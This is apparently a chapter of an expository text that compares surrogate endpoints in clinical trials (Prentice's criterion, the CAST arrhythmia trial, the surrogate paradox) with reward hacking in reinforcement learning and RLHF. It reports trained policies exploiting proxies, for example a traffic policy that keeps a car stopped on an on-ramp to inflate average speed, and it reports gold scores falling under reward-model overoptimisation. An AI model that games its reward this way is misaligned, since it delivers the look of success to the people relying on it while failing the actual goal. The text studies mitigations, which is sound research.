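Drug trials have relied on proxies for decades. Doctors want to know whether a drug helps people live longer or feel better, but a trial that waits for deaths can take years and need many patients. Trials therefore often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier or cheaper marker such as blood pressure or tumour size. The surrogate replaces what Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, call clinically meaningful endpoints, which directly measure how patients feel, function and survive.

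A marker of this kind, unlike a grader's score, often lies on the causal path to the outcome. For example, lower blood pressure can itself prevent a stroke. In the notation of the Los Angeles trial, the treatment X affects the marker Z, which affects the outcome Y.

### Prentice's criterion

Most definitions of a surrogate in the 1980s required little more than a clear statistical relationship with the outcome and a plausible biological reason for it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed something stricter. A marker counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. He turned this into two conditions that researchers can check against data:

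- among patients with the same marker history, the death rate does not depend on which treatment they received;
- the marker history predicts the death rate.

Under the first condition, a treatment can change the death rate only by changing the marker, so two treatments that produce the same marker histories must produce the same death rate. The second condition rules out markers unrelated to death. Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change the marker in ways whose effects on the death rate cancel exactly.

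The first condition is hard to satisfy. Prentice's colleagues were studying whether trials of mammography could count cases of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers outside it carry hardly any risk of death, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they attended screening.

A marker that meets the criterion for some treatments may fail it for others. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Tumour shrinkage would likewise be a poor surrogate for survival if a cancer treatment had lethal side effects, because those effects don't act through the tumour.

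### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die, even after accounting for how well the heart pumps. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began to produce results, nobody had shown that doing so saved lives. Both drugs were already on the market, and *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a 1989 editorial by the cardiologist James Maloney, cites their manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

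The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the study record of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes the design. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs without blinding. Patients entered the main trial only if they tolerated a drug and, while they were taking it, their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

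This design gave the proxy a favourable test, because everyone who entered the randomised phase had already responded to a drug. As *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits met the standard. The investigators followed them for an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
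| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so the investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, but the investigators stopped that part early too because more patients died on the drug.

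Patients with fewer extra beats did live longer, as originally observed. But those patients had few extra beats for natural reasons, and the drugs lowered the count in a different way. The count therefore predicted survival poorly in patients on the drugs, though it had predicted it well in the earlier studies. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, by contrast improved survival in similar patients, and Maloney notes that this benefit was apparently unrelated to any suppression of extra beats.

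### When a marker becomes a target

Pearl and Bareinboim use surrogates as an example of transport between two times instead of two places. A long trial measures a drug's effects on both a marker and the outcome, and researchers conclude that the marker is a good surrogate. Manufacturers then have a reason to look for more direct ways to change the marker. If cholesterol predicts heart disease, for example, they will rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol then responds to treatment differently than it did in the original trial, and researchers want to know how the new substances affect heart disease without running another long trial.

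In their diagram, the treatment affects the outcome both through the marker and directly (X → Z → Y and X → Y). Unrecorded causes may influence both who takes the treatment and who falls ill. The only selection node S points at the marker, because only the marker's response to treatment has changed. Then

P∗(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s∗) · P(z|do(x), s∗)

= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P∗(z|do(x))

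= Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P∗(z|x).

The first steps follow the age example, with marker level in place of age. The marker is S-admissible because every path from S to the outcome runs through it. The last line replaces an imposed treatment with an observed one, which requires that no hidden cause affects both the treatment and the marker. People who choose the treatment then have the same marker levels as everyone would have if they all received it. The first factor comes from the old trial and the second from records of the new population.

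The final step is often doubtful because people who choose a cholesterol drug may also change their diet. Researchers can avoid this step by running a short randomised trial that measures only the marker, then using the formula in the third line.

The diagram also assumes, less obviously, that no hidden variable causes both the marker and the outcome. If such a variable U existed, holding the marker fixed would open the path S → Z ← U → Y, and the third line would fail. Randomising the treatment does not prevent this, because it does not randomise the marker.

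The formula is less strict than Prentice's criterion in one respect. It allows the treatment to affect the outcome directly, as long as this direct effect is the same as in the original trial.

Suppose that without treatment 40% of patients have a good marker level. Those with a good level have a 5% risk of death and those with a bad level a 10% risk, so 8% die overall. A drug with no direct effect on death raises the share with a good level to 50%, and 7.5% die. A later version raises it to 60%. The formula predicts that 7% will die (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10%).

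Now suppose that the later version is a different compound that also adds five percentage points to the risk of death at every marker level. The formula still gives 7%, but the true figure is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%. More patients die with this drug than would die with no treatment, even though it improves the marker more than its predecessor did.

The new compound's direct effect gives the selection diagram a second selection node that points at the outcome, so P(y|do(x), z) no longer carries over and the formula does not apply. That factor can be estimated only from data on deaths among people taking the new compound.

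Another way to draw the same problem is closer to the case of a trained policy. If X records exactly which compound a patient took, the biology of death is the same in both settings and no selection node points at Y. But nobody in the original trial took the new compound, so overlap fails. Either way, the old data contain no information about the new compound's direct effect.

### The surrogate paradox

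Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the marker and an improved marker benefits the outcome, yet the treatment harms the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with markers that satisfy several of the formal criteria then in use. Later authors also use the term when the marker is merely associated with a better outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the marker is known to have a beneficial effect on the outcome on average.

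The simplest cause is a harmful direct effect that outweighs the benefit through the marker, as with the invented compound. But a direct effect does not always make a marker useless for comparing treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on survival in cancer trials, considers a drug with a risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk is unrelated to the marker, larger improvements in the marker can still go with larger improvements in survival. But if the risk grows as the benefit grows, improving the marker may not improve survival.

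The paradox, in the looser sense of the term, can also arise when the marker and the outcome are confounded. Suppose a severe infection causes both fever and death, while the fever itself helps the body fight the infection. Patients with lower temperatures will die less often, because most of them have milder infections. But a drug that only lowers temperature will raise the death rate. A similar mistake was possible in CAST. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third less risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other known differences. Anyone who compared only these two groups might have concluded that the drugs saved lives.

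The least obvious cause is that average effects need not chain together. A drug may improve the marker in one group of patients while the marker matters for survival only in another. The figures for the invented compound can arise in exactly this way:

| | Share with good marker | Deaths, good marker | Deaths, bad marker | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 40% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
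| New compound | 60% | 10% | 15% | 12% |

Suppose the compound affects the risk of death only through the marker. In 60% of patients, it changes the marker level from bad to good, but their risk of death is 10% at either level. In the other 40%, it changes the level from good to bad, which raises their risk from 5% to 15%. The compound improves the marker on average, and a good marker level lowers the average risk of death by four percentage points (0.4 × 10). Yet the compound raises the average risk of death by four points, because it worsens the marker in the only patients whose risk depends on it.

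Both explanations are consistent with every number in the table, so a larger trial would not distinguish between them. The difference matters for the next drug because a purer compound that moves the marker in the same patients would save lives if the harm is direct, but would achieve nothing if the harm comes from moving the marker the wrong way in vulnerable patients. CAST likewise showed that the drugs killed people, but not how. Maloney suggests that a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, which would be a direct effect, but he adds that the trial's data did not clearly define the cause of the deaths.

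*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- patients with better marker levels tend to have better outcomes;
- the treatment makes it at least as likely that a patient's marker will exceed any given level;
- at any given marker level, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The table satisfies the first two and fails the third. For a new drug, a short trial can check the second, but checking the third requires outcome data from patients who have taken the drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

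### Validation across many trials

A single trial can show that a marker predicts the outcome among its patients, but it takes many trials to show that a drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers estimate both effects in each trial and measure how closely they are related across trials. They call this relationship *trial-level surrogacy*, as distinct from the *individual-level* association among patients. In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues report separate measures of the two for five schizophrenia trials.

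Extra heartbeats predict death well in individual patients, but a drug's effect on them is a poor predictor of its effect on deaths. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats and increased deaths, while beta blockers reduced deaths for reasons apparently unrelated to suppression. A graph of those trials would not have shown fewer deaths with greater suppression.

This kind of validation requires weaker assumptions than the transport formula, because it allows direct effects to vary between drugs. In selection-diagram terms, it allows a selection node at the outcome and uses past trials to estimate how much difference that node usually makes. To predict the next drug's effect, researchers must assume that the new trial resembles a random draw from the same collection as the old ones. That assumption is plausible for a drug that works like its predecessors, but much less plausible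 for one designed to move the marker by a new route. Adding more trials of the old kind does not make it more plausible for the new drug.

Recent methods try to make the remaining uncertainty explicit. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, start from the fact that no patient is ever both treated and untreated in the same trial. Let Δ_Y be the difference that treatment makes to one patient's outcome, and Δ_Z the difference it makes to that patient's marker. In the simplest version, they score a surrogate by

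R(β) = E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − β · Δ_Z)²],

which is the reduction in squared error from using β · Δ_Z to predict each patient's benefit. A score of zero is no better than ignoring the marker, and a negative score is worse. The data do not determine R, because they do not reveal how a patient's treated and untreated results go together. The method therefore considers a range of possibilities that fit the data and chooses the β with the best worst-case score. When the data leave open that the marker is misleading, β shrinks towards zero.

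Liu and colleagues apply this to kidney trials, evaluating the change in kidney function at 18 months as a surrogate for the change at two years. They also extend the method to a new population for which researchers have only baseline patient data. The extension assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond alike in both populations, which amounts to a selection node that points only at those characteristics. The extension can therefore account for older or sicker patients, but not for a new drug with a different direct effect.

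Liu and colleagues survey work by other researchers who allow the relationship between marker and outcome in a future study to differ from the one in past trials, and calculate how large a difference would overturn the conclusion. Someone still has to judge how much the relationship might differ for the next drug. Before CAST, a reasonable estimate based on the link between extra heartbeats and death would have been too small, because that link came from patients whose low counts were not caused by encainide or flecainide.

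## How far a policy may move in simulated traffic, pandemic and glucose control

Before CAST, nobody could measure how much patients taking encainide would differ from the cases behind the earlier statistics. Simulators allow this kind of measurement because researchers can compute both the goal and the proxy at every step. They can train a policy on the proxy alone, check what happened to the goal, and penalise the policy for moving too far from the situations in which the proxy worked.

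*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) did this in five environments. The traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations came from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which constructed nine faulty proxies to study how training exploits them. Some of these proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others replaced a quantity with a related one or measured it over too narrow a domain.

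| Environment | What the policy controls | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway | Short commuting times | High average speed |
| Pandemic | The level of lockdown | Few infections at low social and political cost | The same, without the political cost |
| Glucose | Insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Low health risk | Low cost of treatment |
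| Language model | Answers to prompts | Score from a large reward model | Score from a much smaller one |
| Tomato garden | A robot on a small grid | Watered tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered, as they all do from the sprinkler's square |

A reward model is a network that scores answers, so in the language-model case the "goal" is really a better proxy.

### Correlated proxies

Each environment has a *reference policy*, π₀. It imitates a standard model of human driving in traffic, a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies in the pandemic, and a conventional insulin controller in glucose control. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes this policy as representing the behaviour that designers had in mind when they wrote the proxy, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

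A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the goal across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy achieves less of the goal than the reference policy does. This definition excludes proxies unrelated to the goal, and mediocre policies that still do at least as well as the reference policy. It allows the proxy and the goal to differ by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits. Many learned proxies are r-correlated. If a proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the goal's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

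In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learned to keep a car stopped on the on-ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes.

In the selection diagram for this case, the only selection node points at the action, because training changes neither the simulator's rules nor the two reward functions. The goal is a fixed function of state and action, so its value for a given state and action stays exactly the same after training. But its average at a given speed changes, because a high average speed can now occur when a ramp is blocked.

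### A limit on the loss

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much of the goal a policy achieves after moving a given distance. Let m and g be the proxy and the goal, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. As before, E₀ is an average under the reference policy, E_π is an average under the new one, and w is the density ratio between them. Their Theorem 5.1 is then

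E_π[g] ≥ (1/r) · (E_π[m] − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The left-hand side is the policy's improvement over the reference, in standard deviations of the goal. The right-hand side contains its improvement in the proxy, minus a penalty that grows with the distance moved and shrinks as the correlation rises.

The proof regresses the proxy on the goal, which leaves a residual u = m − r · g. Under the reference policy, u has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Therefore

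E_π[m] − r · E_π[g] = E_π[u]

= E₀[w · u]

= E₀[(w − 1) · u]

≤ √χ² · √(1 − r²).

The second line requires overlap, and the third holds because u averages zero under the reference policy. The last line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares. Rearranging gives the theorem. This bound requires only a single correlation, whereas the covariance formula for a calibrated proxy required a residual for every output.

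In the earlier example of sound, weak and padded outputs, r is 0.96 and the goal's standard deviation is 0.49. The table applies the theorem to the heavily trained policy from that example and to one that has moved much less.

| | Heavily trained | Lightly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of sound, weak and padded outputs | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.17, 0.03 |
| Gain on the proxy, in standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.43 |
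| χ² | 20.3 | 0.19 |
| Penalty, √((1 − r²) · χ²) | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Lower bound on the change in success rate | −0.31 | +0.16 |
| Actual change in success rate | −0.30 | +0.20 |

The heavily trained policy has the higher score, but the theorem does not guarantee that it has improved, and its actual loss is almost as large as the bound allows. The lightly trained policy has a certified gain of at least 0.16, which required no labels for new outputs.

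To use the bound in training, developers can maximise

E_π[M] − λ · √χ², where λ = σ_M · √(1 − r²)

and σ_M is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The reference policy has χ² = 0, so relative to its own proxy score it gains nothing and pays nothing. An exact optimiser would leave it only for a policy whose gain on the proxy exceeds the penalty, and the theorem guarantees that such a policy is also better on the goal.

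However, a weak proxy can certify only a small gain unless χ² is large. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the certified gain never exceeds √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With r = 0.5, this limit is 0.27 · √χ², so certifying a gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² of at least 14.

### Measuring distance on states as well as actions

A dose of insulin changes the blood sugar at which the policy chooses the next dose, whereas when a language model answers separate questions, one answer does not affect what the next user asks. The diagram for the control problems therefore has an arrow from each action to the next state. A change in how the policy chooses actions, marked by a selection node at the action, also changes the mix of states, even though the patient's biology is the same.

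For this reason, w and χ² in the theorem compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Developers who train language models usually penalise the difference between the two policies' choices in the same state instead.

The glucose simulator shows why penalizing only differences between a policy's choices and the reference policy's can fail. A policy trained on treatment cost was only a little more likely than the reference policy to choose a slightly smaller dose at any given moment, but the small reductions accumulated and moved the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in choices would have been small, while a penalty on differences in occupancy (how often the patient is in each state) would have been large.

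Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that none of the usual penalties that compare only the policies' choices can guarantee improvement. Their counterexample includes a good state and a bad state that the policy can never leave. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of moving from the good state to the bad one at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The two policies choose almost identically, yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from 50% to 67%. If the proxy scores the bad state above the good one, the new policy can pass the penalised test while doing worse on the goal.

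The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a model gives single answers to separate prompts, but they differ when it holds long conversations or uses tools, because its actions then affect what it sees later.

### Why χ² penalises rare cases more than KL divergence

The usual penalty in language-model training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both measures can be written as averages under the new policy:

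KL = E_π[log w]

χ² = E_π[w] − 1.

For the padded outputs in the example, w is 32.5 and its logarithm is 3.5. If they had made up one in ten thousand of the reference outputs instead of one in fifty, w would be 6,500, two hundred times larger, but its logarithm would be only 8.8. A policy under a KL penalty can therefore shift much of its probability to very rare outputs for a modest penalty, even though the validation data contain the least evidence about those outputs. Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy make this shift more dangerous.

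The language-model experiment fits this account. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine strengths for each penalty. The trained model beat the reference model at every χ² strength they tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, but at only two KL strengths, 0.025 and 0.08. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the best-tuned models' answers with the reference model's. Across five training runs, the χ² models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The range for the KL models was wider, from 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

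### Results in the five environments

The occupancy penalty is hard to compute because nobody can list all the states, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the reference policy's states and actions from the new policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator would output log w. They subtract a penalty based on this output from the proxy reward, update the policy, and repeat. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

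The table shows each policy's median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
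| χ² on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy produced reward hacking in all five environments. The χ² penalty on states and actions produced a policy better than the reference in all four environments where they tested it. In traffic and glucose control, it closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalties on choices alone prevented the collapse but left the policy no better than the reference, or barely so. χ² was not always better than KL: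 in the pandemic simulator, the best result came from KL on states. (The last row is not a strict ceiling either, since two of the penalised policies beat it in the tomato garden.)

These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way would not need a proxy. The results also depended heavily on the strength. In traffic, halving the best strength of the χ² penalty on states and actions left the median at −1.35, but the standard deviation across runs was 30, so some runs went badly wrong. At a quarter of the best strength, the median was −54.

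In glucose control, too strong a penalty also caused harm. At five times the best strength, the true reward was −113, well below the reference policy's −72.6. Under the theorem, an exact optimiser would at worst have kept the reference policy, so either training stopped far from the optimum or the discriminator's estimate of the distance from the reference policy was wrong. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues had also discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimated χ², which removes some of the rare cases that χ² is supposed to catch.

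### Optimising against every correlated proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the goal as unknown. They consider every possible goal that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. For any given policy, the worst goal assigns low values to whatever the policy does more often than the reference, as far as the correlation allows. In the notation above, the policy's result on that goal is

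r · E_π[m] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[m]²).

This comes from regressing the goal on the proxy instead of the proxy on the goal. The residual is then uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of w that is linear in the proxy cannot contribute to the error. Subtracting E_π[m]² removes that part from the distance, leaving only the movement that the proxy's score does not account for.

In the three-output example, the new formula gives changes of −0.30 and +0.20, which match the actual changes exactly. With only three outputs, just two possible goals have the required mean, variance and correlation, and the real goal is the worse of the two for both policies. In a simulator with millions of states, far more goals meet these requirements, and the real one may be far from the worst.

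Liu and colleagues compared this "max-min" method with ORPO in slightly different versions of the same environments. The worst-case figures below are changes from the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the goal. The true rewards for glucose are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, true reward | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
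| ORPO, true reward | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| Max-min, true reward | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| ORPO, worst case | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Max-min, worst case | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

Max-min has a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, often by a huge margin. ORPO does better on the actual goal in three of the five, though in the pandemic simulator it scores below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking.

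Every trained policy's worst-case figure is negative, while the reference policy's is zero, so none of the trained policies is certified to improve on the reference. An exact optimiser would have returned the reference policy. Most of the trained policies did improve, because the real goal was less adverse than the worst-case one. The experiments are good evidence that penalising distance from the reference helps in practice, but they do not show that the formal guarantee was responsible.

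Knowing more about the goal can make the worst case much less severe. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown, non-negative weights. Using only the proxy's features, they found a positive worst case in both environments where they tried this version, +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. When they recalculated it with the true reward's features, which include commuting time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive results had depended on a feature list that left out part of what the designers wanted.

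### Choosing the correlation

Both methods require r, and converting the result into real units also requires the goal's standard deviation. Neither quantity can be computed from the proxy alone. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the goal directly on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculating a confidence interval for r, and using its lower end. This is sensible, but it can fail if the sample misses rare failures. In the three-output example, a sample without the padded outputs would give an estimated correlation of exactly 1, and the penalty would disappear.

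In their own experiments, they trained policies at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best worst-case result. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of penalty strength, this does not use the true reward. The choice of r matters because, in the four environments other than the language model, the max-min policy achieved less of the goal than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 combinations of environment and r. ORPO fell short in 21 of 36 at the corresponding penalty strengths, though the shortfall was tiny in several pandemic runs.

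Overestimating r makes failure likely because the method then relies too much on the proxy. Failures at low values are harder to explain. With r = 0.1, the glucose policy scored −169, about twice as far below zero as the reference policy. The more likely cause is error in the training or in the estimated distance, as with ORPO's glucose result. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution, but a perfectly cautious optimiser would have kept the reference policy.

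The two papers also report conflicting results for the tomato garden. Laidlaw and colleagues report true rewards of 8.0 and 8.6 for ORPO at penalty strengths of 0.05 and 0.025. Liu and colleagues tested nine strengths over nearly the same range and never got an average above 0.84, although their best-tuned ORPO policy reached 9.10. Anyone using ORPO on a new problem would need to check that the training had worked, as well as that the penalty was the one the theorem recommends.

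### States the reference policy never reached

If the new policy enters a state that the reference policy never visits, w is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. An exact penalty would prevent this, but an estimated one may not. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time in combinations of state and action with no counterpart in the reference data. They traced this to the discriminator, which had received too few updates to detect unfamiliar states. Training it more thoroughly halved the figure, and the max-min policy spent no time in such combinations.

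Liu and colleagues left states that the reference policy never visits out of the worst-case figures, because nothing limits how bad such a state could be. In the tomato garden, ORPO spent 0.025% of its time in these states. If they scored 10,000 standard deviations below average on the goal, they would add 2.5 to a worst-case loss of 1.5. The discriminator found no such states in the pandemic or glucose simulators, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

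If a policy can improve only by doing something the reference policy never does, the bound cannot certify the improvement and the penalty discourages it. Even within the reference policy's range, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every r between 0 and 1 where some policy improves both the proxy and the goal, yet the bound never rises above zero. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty may have held back improvement. Training on the true reward raised the score from −12.26 to −2.65, but the best penalised policy reached only −10.24. The reference policy had learned from lockdown strategies that governments used or researchers wrote by hand, and a much better strategy may look like none of them.

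## Learned reward models in training from human feedback

The designers of those simulators could write their proxies by hand. Nobody has a formula for a good answer in ordinary prose, so developers of language models usually learn the proxy from people's choices. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller sees a prompt x with two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score M(x,a), on the assumption that

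P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(M(x,b) − M(x,a))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt would fit the choices equally well.

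The simplest way to use the score is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually to maximise E_π[M] − λ · KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The selection diagram is the base diagram for a trained policy. Developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so the only selection node points at the answer A. A learned proxy has the extra weakness that fitting reduced its errors only on the kinds of answers that labellers compared.

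### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring the damage from over-optimising a proxy with human labels would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its score as the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

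The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let R be the gain in gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

R = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model and β shrank as the model grew, so larger reward models had higher peaks, at larger d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

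Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in that score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the proxy would then keep rewarding length after added length had stopped improving the answers.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, though the paper warns that this may depend on the training settings. KL distance was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain.

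The gold labels were perfect by construction, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make about what they want. It also used a separate reward model, whereas *direct alignment* methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve, including its peak, also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

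### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a reward model almost nothing, and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. If a policy stays within a KL divergence of K and developers have N comparisons, its average gain is at most

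σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}).

The term in N arises because comparisons give no information about an answer that appears in none of them, so the expected value of such an answer is just the mean. N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN are relevant to the prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of k Gaussian draws is at most about σ√(2 log k) above the mean, and here k is about 2pN. This is a form of overlap condition, since optimisation can improve on the mean only by choosing answers that the data cover.

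The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. By the same formula, a KL budget much larger than log(pN) gives no additional benefit.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied N from 600 to 300,000. With noise-free labels, the peak gold score closely followed √(log N), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, though, log N fitted about equally well (0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The team also increased N only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

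The theory explains why the gold score rises and why it has a ceiling, but not why it later falls. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling by using a proxy that equals each answer's expected quality given the data. Optimising such a proxy never lowers expected quality, but real reward models have no such guarantee. In the experiments, the team found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer does not have.

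### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a developer can in principle avoid the fall by making the reward model accurate enough, but that no fixed level of accuracy is enough for every data distribution.

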